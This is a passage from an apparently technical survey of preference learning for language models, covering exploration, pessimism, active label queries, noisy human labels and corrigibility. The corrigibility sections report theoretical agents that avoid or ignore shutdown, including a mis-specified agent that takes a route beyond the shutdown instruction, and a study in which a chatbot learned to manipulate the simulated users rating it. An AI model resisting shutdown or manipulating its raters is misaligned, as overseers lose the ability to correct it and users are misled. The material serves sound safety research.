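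Their own algorithm is also optimistic, but it gives less weight to labels on comparisons it was very uncertain about. When only the reward is unknown, its regret is of order √(K/M) + ω, so it works well if ω is small. In the 70% example, suppose accurate judges would choose the worse answer only 30% of the time. Each such comparison adds 0.4 to ω, so 10,000 of them add 4,000. If people keep misjudging responses at this rate, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall will shrink.

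These results show that optimism can exploit biased labels, but not that it does worse than passive exploration, which Shi and colleagues do not analyze. A proof in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that exploring too little can also make an algorithm vulnerable to wrong feedback. If an algorithm's regret with accurate feedback grows no faster than Tᵃ over T rounds, then in some problems errors with a total size of order T^((1+a)/2) are enough to make it fail completely. For T = 10,000, that is about 1,000 if a is 0.5 and 3,200 if a is 0.75. The algorithm with the smaller a learns faster but is easier to mislead, because it rarely tries options that look poor, so fewer errors can hide a good one.

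### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared language models trained with and without an exploration bonus on human labels whose errors the researchers could identify. The main studies of these bonuses got their labels from reward models, AI judges or test programs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tested active selection with crowd labels and found no gain, but that test used simulated control tasks and did not separate random labeling errors from systematic ones.

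Researchers could test this directly with the reading questions from Wen and colleagues or with programs that have a full set of tests. They would run online DPO without an exploration bonus, with the bonus and with uncertainty-based queries. They would run each version once with labels from people under time pressure and once with answer-key labels, flipped at random to match the people's overall error rate. If the argument is right, the bonus should increase the share of wrong human labels and widen the gap between approval and correctness. With the randomly flipped labels, approval and correctness should stay close.

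The researchers should also record how likely each response was under the reference policy, to check whether people judge unfamiliar responses less accurately. Detecting an increase in wrong labels from 30% to 35% would take about 1,400 labels per version, or more if each person provides many of them.

### Correcting the labels

Many noise-aware methods change the training loss rather than the questions. The simplest assume that every label flips with the same known probability ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected DPO loss:

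[(1 − ε) · L(y_w, y_l) − ε · L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L(y_w, y_l) is the ordinary loss with y_w as the preferred response. Averaged over random flips, the terms for the wrong order cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on the correct labels.

Correcting for random label flips amplifies the effect of systematic misjudgment. If people prefer the worse answer 70% of the time and training corrects for an assumed 10% flip rate, the estimated preference for that answer rises to 75%. Its estimated advantage rises from 0.85 to 1.10. At β = 0.1, its odds then increase about 59,000-fold instead of 4,800-fold.

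*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability vary between comparisons and estimates it during training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie. It did better than the alternatives at every flip rate from 5% to 30% in tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the flips were random. The choices in the 70% example fit two explanations equally well. The preferred answer may be better by 0.85, or it may be worse and people reliably get the comparison backwards. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence or assumptions beyond the labels.

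*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead lowers rewards where annotators disagree. This is a sensible precaution for ambiguous cases, but if nearly all annotators make the same mistake, there is little disagreement to detect, as with reward models that share an error.

### Choosing who answers

An acquisition rule can also take the annotator's reliability into account. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a model in which the probability of preferring the first response is

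σ(c · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))),

where c measures the annotator's reliability. For a close pair, the information in a label is proportional to c². An annotator with c = 2 therefore provides about four times as much information as one with c = 1, and is worth asking even at three times the price. Some methods choose the comparison and the annotator together, and one allows reliability to differ between types of prompt.

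If c is positive, annotators choose the better response more than half the time on every comparison, so expert routing of this kind handles only random error. A negative c can represent people who reliably get a comparison backwards. But reversing the sign of every c and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so finding out which annotators are right requires some comparisons with known answers.

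In *Preference VLM* (2025), a vision-language model supplies the labels, and people review some of those that conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions. This can catch isolated mistakes. However, if the reward model has already learned a systematic mistake, its predictions will match the wrong labels and nobody will review them.

Acquisition rules could also favor pairs that people can judge well. The rules that worked best for Melikidze and colleagues select pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, which should be easier to compare. Their labels came from an AI judge, so it is still unknown whether choosing such pairs reduces human mistakes.

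### Helping people judge

Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as AI responses grow more complex. They suggest that people could check an AI-written explanation of why one response is better. The quality of such help affects how accurately people judge. In *RubricBench* (2026), people comparing responses were 92% accurate with criteria written by people but only 61% accurate with criteria written by a model.

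Automatic checks can also miss errors or replace one problem with another. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs from a model's internal states. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

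Another approach is to model what people can see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where standard RLHF had failed, and the method found the best policy in three. They attribute one success to luck, because the choices still did not fully determine the reward. The method also requires knowing what people believe when they see only part of the behavior, which is hard to specify for a real task.

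More time may help labelers most where the evidence is available but slow to check. The answer key for the reading task came from people who worked without a time limit. If the tenfold reduction in labels also holds with human labelers, they could spend ten times as long on each comparison in the same total time.

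## Whether asking people amounts to deferring to them

Giving people more time can make their answers more accurate, but it does not determine how much those answers count. Suppose a reward model scores response A above response B, but a person prefers B. If the system asks for information, it treats the person's choice as evidence and may still favor A. If the person's choice is binding, the system must select B in this comparison, whatever the reward model predicts. Accepting correction goes further, because people can then change the system or shut it down even when it is confident that they are wrong.

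Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites Nate Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition, under which a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair safety measures that break.

Choosing queries by uncertainty gathers information from people without deferring to them. In the Google DeepMind system, for example, the language model writes the responses, but the training algorithm picks which pair people label. The label is then pooled with all the others. If people preferred A in 80 of 100 comparisons, one more vote for B lowers the estimated preference from 80% to 79.2%, and training still favors A. This is sensible when labels are noisy, but it means the person who voted for B did not decide which response training favors.

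### The off-switch game

There is nevertheless a good argument that an uncertain system should leave decisions to people. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot whose goal is to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that is. It can take an action worth U to the person, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains

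Δ = E[p(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where p(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U. A perfectly rational person allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8 on average, because the person stops the action when it is harmful, so Δ is 4.

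People also make mistakes. If the person decides correctly with probability q, waiting earns 8q − 4(1 − q), which is more than 4 only if q is above two thirds. The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the person has to be:

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Accuracy needed for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | Above 67% |
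| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | Above 98% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a condition for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is best if

σ² · E[p′(U)] > |μ| · P(correction).

The slope p′ measures how closely the person's decision follows U. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. Suppose μ = 1 and the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U)). If σ = 1, the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.30, so the robot acts without waiting. If σ = 2, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 0.35, so the robot waits.

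Uncertainty-based queries follow similar reasoning, since they leave the judgment to people where the system is least certain. Kaufmann and colleagues note that an agent's queries may also show the people answering them how far its reward learning has progressed.

But the robot waits because the person's decision determines what happens, which isn't true of a preference label. The result also assumes that the robot already tries to maximize the person's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting a robot to do this a difficult open problem. It instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates.

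Even an agent with the right aim may have reason not to wait for a person's decision if it knows things the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove that such an agent sometimes avoids shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, because the person may stop an action the agent knows to be good. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the agent wait less often.

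The robot's incentive to defer also disappears as it learns. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, when the person is fallible, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain. A robot that has learned all it can from people therefore has no reason to wait for them, even if its conclusions are wrong.

### Uncertainty inside a wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove an agent's incentive to obey. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. A correctly programmed agent will listen to the person, because advice can reveal whether the risky action is worth 2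 or −50.

There is a 10% chance, however, that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the agent calculates the value as 2 + 52θ. It is still uncertain about θ, but it now expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action. Both values are better than those of the safe action and shutting down, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice.

In 5% of cases, the agent has the error and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty agent ignores it. If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to obey that instruction, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average.

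A reward ensemble can fail in the same way if none of its members represents the feature that matters. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot whose model lacks relevant features obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. It therefore recommends a more complex model when designers are unsure. Carey doubts that this can go far enough, because no practical system can be uncertain about everything that might matter.

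### Agents that let a mentor act

An agent can also ask for an answer it must follow. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent with a mentor, who may be a person. When the agent asks, the mentor chooses the next action.

The agent keeps a probability for each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of the total probability, and plans for the worst of them. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks the mentor when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its worst-case value is zero.

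For example, suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If the mentor's sampled value is 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the agent asks 20% of the time. If its worst-case value rises to 0.8, it asks 5% of the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of asking falls to zero.

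They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause certain kinds of events. For instance, if nobody has yet deleted a company's records, the agent is very unlikely to delete them before the mentor does. The designers don't need to list such events in advance.

Letting the mentor act has an advantage over asking for approval because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, people may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have carried out themselves. Preference labels are a form of approval, because people choose between responses that the model wrote. Asking someone to write the response would be closer to a mentor query, but it would take longer and limit the model to what people can produce.

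The guarantees assume that the true environment is among the world models the agent considers and that the mentor's behavior is among its mentor models. If both assumptions hold, the agent stops asking because it has learned enough, but otherwise it might stop while still wrong, as in Carey's example. Building the agent exactly would also require far too much computation.

### Confidence thresholds

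Preference training with a confidence threshold raises the same concern. Ji and colleagues tested their method, ADPO, with four thresholds. The higher the threshold, the fewer comparisons the model labels itself:

| Threshold | Confidence above which the model labels the pair | Labels requested | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 16,000 | 48.4 | 20.4 | 58.1 |
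| 1.3 | 79% | 24,000 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 58.6 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 32,000 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 59.0 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 43,000 | 43.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 |

The average score barely changes, but the effect on mathematics is large. The model scored 27.9 on GSM8K before preference training. With the lowest threshold, it labeled about three quarters of the comparisons itself, and its score fell to 20.4. But the lowest threshold gave the best result on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

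The decline could be due to misplaced confidence about mathematical answers, though Ji and colleagues suspect overfitting and unstable training. Comparing the model's own labels with those already in the dataset would help show which explanation is right.

Training on confident predictions also reinforces them, because a label the model assigns itself always agrees with its prediction. The update widens the margin and makes the model more confident about similar pairs, so it is less likely to send those pairs to people. Muldrew and colleagues' rule selects the pairs with the largest margins, which gives people more opportunity to contradict the model, although their answers are still only training data.

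### Routing between people and AI labelers

Many newer systems combine a few human labels with many from AI. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts by having GPT-4o label every comparison. The system trains a reward model on these labels and ranks the comparisons by how strongly the model's scores support each label. It keeps the labels that the scores strongly support and reverses the ones they contradict most strongly, without asking a person. People label the comparisons with the next strongest contradictions, where the AI label is also likely to be wrong but less clearly so. The system then trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

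On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness, agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the comparisons. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Each human label on a chosen comparison improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a random one on HH-RLHF, and about 5 times as much on TL;DR. Random checks are inefficient because GPT-4o is already right about three quarters of the time, so checking 6% of its labels at random corrects only about 1.5% of all the labels.

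The human answers had this effect only because the system gave them extra weight. In one test, it counted each human label once and did not filter out doubtful AI labels. People labeled a fifth of the comparisons in the training sample over five rounds, but accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With the extra weight and the filter, accuracy reached 87.7%.

Even then, the answers were not binding. The final reward model relabeled the whole dataset, so it could overrule a person on a comparison that the person had judged. Policies trained with DPO on these labels nevertheless did better than policies trained entirely on human labels. The table shows win rates against the model before preference training:

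| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the gain over human labels to removing noise and bias. If they are right, treating every human label as binding would have lowered quality. But the judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may share some of GPT-4o's preferences. A comparison judged by people would be stronger evidence.

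*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, making the answers binding but getting them from an AI. Its reward model compares two responses at a time and estimates its epistemic uncertainty separately from the randomness of labels. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a stronger model judges the pair, and its verdict replaces the reward model's prediction in the policy update. With the same number of calls to the judge, choosing comparisons by uncertainty was more accurate than choosing them at random.

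When this system is uncertain, it defers to another AI, the judge, rather than to people. The uncertainty estimate was useful because the reward model made more mistakes where uncertainty was high. The judge can also be much more accurate than a reward model. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, while a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

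Automatic labeling can extend human judgment to much larger datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used people to verify fewer than 500,000 comparisons and curated tens of millions more automatically. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the initial set brought almost no improvement, while adding curated ones helped steadily. Fewer than 20 trained annotators took part, so any bias they shared could affect tens of millions of labels.

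### Who chooses the questions

Whoever selects the questions can influence what the system learns, even if every answer is honest. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child would earn a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if banking is the goal, but only 1 for becoming a doctor if medicine is. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can make banking the goal, and so earn the larger reward, by asking the mother.

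Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable, because the learner's actions change which reward function it can expect to learn. An unriggable process prevents this on average, but the learner can still benefit from influencing which reward function it learns. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent's goal is for white or black to win a chess game, and the agent plays the matching side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without changing which side it will play. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent benefits from swapping because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

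They therefore propose the stricter requirement that the process be uninfluenceable. The correct reward function must depend only on facts about the world, so the learner's actions can reveal it but not change it. The career example meets this requirement if the parents are certain to agree, since asking either one then reveals the same fact.

The acquisition rules used in preference training don't create that incentive, because they select queries for uncertainty or information rather than for an easy goal. They can still influence the result by accident. If annotators disagree, the choice of annotator matters, just as the choice of parent does.

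The choice of prompts can change what a reward model learns even if everyone agrees. Suppose people prefer the longer answer 70% of the time when they want an explanation and 30% of the time when they want a fact, but the model can learn only one overall preference about length. If 80% of the labeled prompts ask for explanations and the rest for facts, longer answers win 62% of comparisons, and the model learns to favor them everywhere. With the proportions reversed, longer answers win only 38%, and the model learns to favor shorter ones.

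The language model also has some influence, because it writes the responses that people compare. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to manipulate the simulated users who rated it, even though it had no control over which conversations they rated.

### Making queries more deferential

Random audits are the simplest improvement. With a threshold of 1.5, ADPO labels about 30,000 comparisons itself. Sending a random 1% of these to people would add 300 labels to the 32,000 it already requests. If the model's average confidence on those 300 is 90%, people should disagree with 30 of its predictions, give or take 5. If they disagree with 60, the model is overconfident. An audit can find mistakes that the uncertainty estimate misses, but not errors that people make too.

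RLTHF includes a small check of this kind. Before correcting labels, people review less than 0.1% of the data (fewer than 100 comparisons in a dataset of 100,000), taken from the comparisons on which the reward model agrees most strongly with the AI labels. This could reveal widespread errors in the AI labels, but it could miss errors confined to one narrow subject. If a subject makes up 1% of the confident comparisons, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

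Developers can also use audit results to set the threshold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, so inflating the uncertainty is not a solution. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) instead measures how much error remains when experts label everything above a given level of uncertainty. In a test on the political bias of news articles, choosing between two language models and sending uncertain cases to experts saved about 42% of the expert labels, with an error of 4.6%. Using one model alone saved 14% or 8%, depending on the model. A measured error rate gives developers a reason to trust the threshold, as long as later data resemble the data used to measure it.

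Making answers binding would give people more authority, but individual mistakes would do more harm. If each person judges a comparison correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Collecting several labels per comparison would be too expensive for routine training, but would make more sense for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model that has started to produce a new kind of response.

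Developers can stop a training run or discard a reward model, however confident its predictions are, because they control the training process. Query selection does not add to this power. Whether the finished model would accept correction depends instead on the behavior that training rewarded.

A hard-coded rule to obey also works only if the system cannot avoid the situations where the rule applies. In a variant of Carey's example, the faulty agent takes a route where nobody can give it the shutdown instruction. A confidence threshold leaves a similar gap, because people never see harmful responses that the reward model is confident about. Random audits narrow this gap, since the chance of an audit does not depend on the reward model's confidence.

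## Combining exploration, pessimism and queries in one training run

Exploration, queries and pessimism suit different stages of training, so a single run can use all three. While people are still labeling, an exploring policy generates unfamiliar responses and an acquisition rule selects which comparisons they see. Once labeling ends, new data can no longer correct an overestimated reward, so a pessimistic step selects the policy to release. None of the methods below combines all three, but each provides part of such a system.

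### One round with inputs and outputs

A combined system would add a choice of queries to each ordinary online round and a separate release step at the end:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Prompts and the exploring policy | Several responses to each prompt |
| Query | Those responses and the uncertainty in their rewards | One pair per prompt |
| Label | The pairs | People's choices |
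| Fit | All choices so far | Reward estimates with ranges |
| Explore | Upper ends of the ranges | The exploring policy for the next round |
| Release, after the last round | Lower ends of the ranges | The policy that users get |

This example adds a poor answer C, at 0.2 ± 0.1, to the earlier answers A, at 0.7 ± 0.1, and B, at 0.5 ± 0.4. If all three are equally likely under the reference policy and β is 0.1, the exploring policy produces B 73% of the time, A 27% and C only 0.2%, so people mostly compare A with B.

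Suppose their labels narrow B's range to ± 0.1. If B's estimate rises to 0.8, the lower ends are 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A, and the released policy produces B 73% of the time. If B's estimate falls to 0.4, the released policy produces A 95% of the time. A policy that was pessimistic from the start would have produced B less than 1% of the time, so people could rarely have judged it.

### A main policy and an enhancer

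*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses two policies. The main policy maximizes the ordinary reward estimate minus a KL penalty. The second policy, called the enhancer, is used only to make comparisons informative, and each comparison contains one response from each policy. The enhancer's responses can be poor without harming the result, because only the main policy is a candidate for release.

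In the theoretical version, the enhancer maximizes Γ, the uncertainty about the difference in reward between its responses and the main policy's. It must also satisfy

β · KL(enhancer ‖ main policy) ≤ Γ.

The more uncertain the difference in reward is, the further the enhancer may move from the main policy. At β = 0.1, for example, it may move to a KL divergence of 3 only if the difference in reward is uncertain by at least 0.3. As labels accumulate, the uncertainty Γ shrinks and the enhancer has to stay closer to the main policy, so exploration decreases without a schedule.

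For rewards that are linear in d features, Xiong and colleagues prove that the main policy comes within ε of the best penalized score in at least one round. This takes about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, ignoring logarithms, and doesn't require an existing dataset with good coverage. Here γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), where B is the largest absolute reward that training allows. The factor 1/γ² is about 26 for B = 1 but about 22,600 for B = 5, so the guarantee requires far more comparisons when larger rewards are allowed. Developers have to use validation data to find the successful round, because the theorem only proves that one exists.

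The same paper gives a pessimistic algorithm for fixed datasets, which could serve as the release step. It subtracts each response's uncertainty from its estimated reward. In DPO, this adds a margin inside the logistic function, equal to the chosen response's uncertainty minus the rejected one's. Suppose the labels imply that the chosen response is better by 0.5, and the uncertainties are 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one. The margin is 0.3, which leaves a difference of 0.2 for the policy to learn. At β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 7 instead of 148.

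The language model experiments tested online collection but not this pessimistic algorithm. Xiong and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. Offline DPO used 77,000 comparisons. The hybrid method used 25,000 old comparisons and 52,000 new ones, collected over three rounds. A third method, multi-step rejection sampling, trained on the model's own new responses, but a reward model fitted to the old data labeled them. GPT-4 also compared each method with DPO on 100 prompts, with ties counted as half a win:

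| Method | New gold labels during training | Gold reward | GPT-4 score against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | 2.15 | 50% |
| Multi-step rejection sampling | None | 2.59 | 57% |
| Hybrid | 52,000 | 2.67 | 65% |

Most of the gain in gold reward, 0.44 out of 0.52, therefore required no new gold labels. The hybrid method also drew its second response from the reference policy, so this experiment did not test deliberate exploration.

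A larger test with a seven-billion-parameter model did use an enhancer, which picked the best of eight responses according to the reward model. This only roughly follows the theory, because it selects for high reward rather than high uncertainty. After three rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.5%, or 24.2% after correction for length. The corrected rate was still well above that of offline DPO.

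### Adding old comparisons to online exploration

Developers often have a large preference dataset before online training begins, but XPO does not use it. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, add this dataset to XPO and call the result HPO. Each round collects one new comparison and draws γ old ones at random from the dataset (this γ is unrelated to the factor above). The next policy minimizes XPO's loss, with the DPO part computed on both new and old comparisons. The responses in the bonus come from a sampling policy, which can be the reference policy or a mixture of earlier policies. With γ = 0, HPO is the same as XPO. Bose and colleagues warn that a very large γ ties the policy to the old data and may hinder exploration, while a very small γ makes little use of them.

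The old data help even if they contain none of the best responses, because they reduce what online training still has to learn. For linear rewards with d features, let h be the number of directions in feature space that the old data barely cover. HPO's shortfall after T new comparisons is then at most of order

R · e^(2R) · √(d · h / T),

where R is the range of the rewards. In the worst case, no purely online method can guarantee a shortfall of lower order than √(d²/T), and the same limit applies to offline methods with T comparisons. If d is 100 and h is 4, the square root is a fifth as large for HPO, which corresponds to 25 times fewer new comparisons.

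Bose and colleagues conclude that HPO provably beats both approaches whenever h is substantially smaller than d. But only HPO's bound includes the factor R · e^(2R), which is about 7.4 at R = 1 and outweighs the fivefold advantage. Ignoring other constants, the proof shows an advantage at R = 1 only if the old data leave at most one of the 100 directions uncovered.

The experiment was a simulation with 500 possible responses and 100 features. HPO started from 500 old comparisons, on which offline methods did poorly. It came closer to the best policy than online DPO and VPO did with the same total number of comparisons. Bose and colleagues did not test HPO on a language model, and it has no pessimistic release step.

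*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses old data to limit exploration instead. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, uses expert demonstrations to define a set of policies that behave similarly, then uses online preference queries to choose among them. The set's radius shrinks as 1/√n with n demonstrations, and online regret approaches zero as n grows. But unless the experts behave almost optimally, the set may exclude the best policy. The experiments used control tasks rather than language models.

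### Selected queries and a pessimistic policy

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) combines queries with pessimism. Its acquisition rule uses a D-optimal design to choose the comparison and the annotator together. For an annotator with reliability c, the information in a label is proportional to c² · p(1 − p), where p is that annotator's chance of preferring the first response.

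They prove that a less reliable annotator can be more informative. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 2. An annotator with c = 1 prefers the better one 88% of the time, which gives 0.105 units of information. An annotator with c = 2 prefers it 98% of the time, which gives only 0.071 units. The more reliable annotator's answer is so predictable that we learn little from it about the size of the difference.

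After the last query, the method computes each policy's lowest average reward over all reward functions in a confidence region and picks the policy whose lowest average reward is highest. The region is narrow in directions that the selected comparisons covered well. For linear rewards and annotators of known reliability, Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks as 1/√T after T labels, up to logarithmic factors.

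They also ran a simulation to show why pessimism is still needed even with good queries. As labels accumulated, the reward estimate became more accurate, but the policy that maximized it stayed about as far from the best policy, while the pessimistic policy got closer. The estimate can become more accurate on average while the response it ranks highest is still overrated.

### How the three interfere with one another

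An optimism bonus and a pessimism penalty in the same loss can cancel exactly. VPO, from Cen and colleagues, uses the same term with opposite signs for optimism and pessimism, so adding both terms to the loss with equal weight leaves ordinary DPO.

A chi-squared penalty preserves some of the exploration bonus's effect, but often not much. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 1,000 times. The reward model estimates a reward of 0 for every response, but this one's true reward could be as high as 1. At β = 0.1, an optimistic policy produces this response 96% of the time with a KL penalty, but only 0.9% of the time with χPO's combined KL and chi-squared penalty. At that rate, a batch of 64 pairs contains the response about once. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* combines optimism with penalties other than KL by adding the bonus to the reward before computing the best policy,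 but each penalty still limits how often the policy can produce rare responses.

The same penalty can also suppress good responses that exploration found. Suppose hundreds of labels confirm that the rare response has a reward of 1. If the release step uses χPO with the original reference policy, the released model still gives that response only 0.9% of the time, because the penalty still depends on how rare the response is under that policy. The same problem occurs in Barla and colleagues' example. Their remedy, using the source of the data as the reference policy, could also help here. Another option is to measure uncertainty from the comparisons themselves, as Liu and colleagues do.

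A bonus that stays on at release has the opposite effect. Before the new labels in the first example, the optimistic policy gave B 73% of the time. If the estimates of 0.7 and 0.5 are right, its average reward is 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the pessimistic policy. During collection, developers accept this loss of 0.15 to learn about B, but after release they learn nothing from it unless they keep collecting labels.

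Asghari and colleagues separate collecting labels from using the policy more simply. While collecting labels, their policy samples each token from the five most probable ones, which makes the responses more varied. When they measure its performance, it always picks the most probable token. Their KL penalty measures divergence from a moving average of recent policies, so it limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves overall.

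Selected queries cause a different problem, because the reward model learns from comparisons that are not typical. Melikidze and colleagues measured this by training a reward model and a DPO policy on each of their datasets. The policy score is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model score comes from RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. The table shows gains over the starting model:

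| How pairs were chosen | DPO policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One large and one small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The paper treats differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, selecting for uncertainty did not harm the reward model, but it produced a worse policy than random selection. Double Thompson sampling harmed both. It usually picked two strong answers, which gave the training little contrast to learn from. Always comparing answers from the same large model and the same small model gave the best policy but by far the worst reward model.

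No single dataset is therefore best for every later step, although pairs with a large plausible difference did well in both columns. *ActiveDPO* (2025) makes the related argument that queries chosen to improve a separate reward model may not improve the final policy. It instead measures uncertainty in the language model being trained.

Developers can limit the damage by also labeling some randomly chosen comparisons and testing the reward model on them. Selecting response pairs but not prompts helps too. In Asghari and colleagues' system, every prompt gets one label, so the mix of topics stays the same even when the selected pairs are unusual.

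### What developers have disclosed

Published accounts document online rounds and AI labels much better than bonuses or active queries. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic and Meta typically repeated preference training about once a week in their 2022 and 2023 projects, with crowd workers comparing responses from the latest models. For Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, kept them in the training data throughout and added about 1.4 million new ones.

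Several open models described in 2025 used no new human comparisons for this step, according to Melikidze and colleagues:

| Model | Source of the preference | How developers varied or chose the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude (Anthropic) | People | Models from different stages of training |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | People | Different model versions and sampling temperatures |
| Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | AI judge | Responses from many models, paired by a fixed rule |
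| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) and SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | None, since the larger model's response counts as better | One large and one small model from the same family |

Anthropic and Meta tried to make responses more varied, which is also the purpose of an enhancer, but mixing model versions and temperatures does not target uncertainty. The open models' rules are also the same for every prompt, however uncertain the quality of the responses. Neither account mentions an exploration bonus, a chi-squared penalty or an uncertainty-based query in any of these projects.

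This is weak evidence about current practice. Neither account covers how the developers of the strongest closed models collected preference data in 2025 and 2026, so whether they use any of these methods is unknown. The Google DeepMind system shows that a major laboratory is studying active queries, and its prompts came from a collection that the company routinely uses for post-training. But the labels were simulated, and Asghari and colleagues present the system as research, not as the way Google trains its products. The negative result from Oh and colleagues may not hold for larger models, since they tested none above seven billion parameters and leave open what happens at 70 billion or more.
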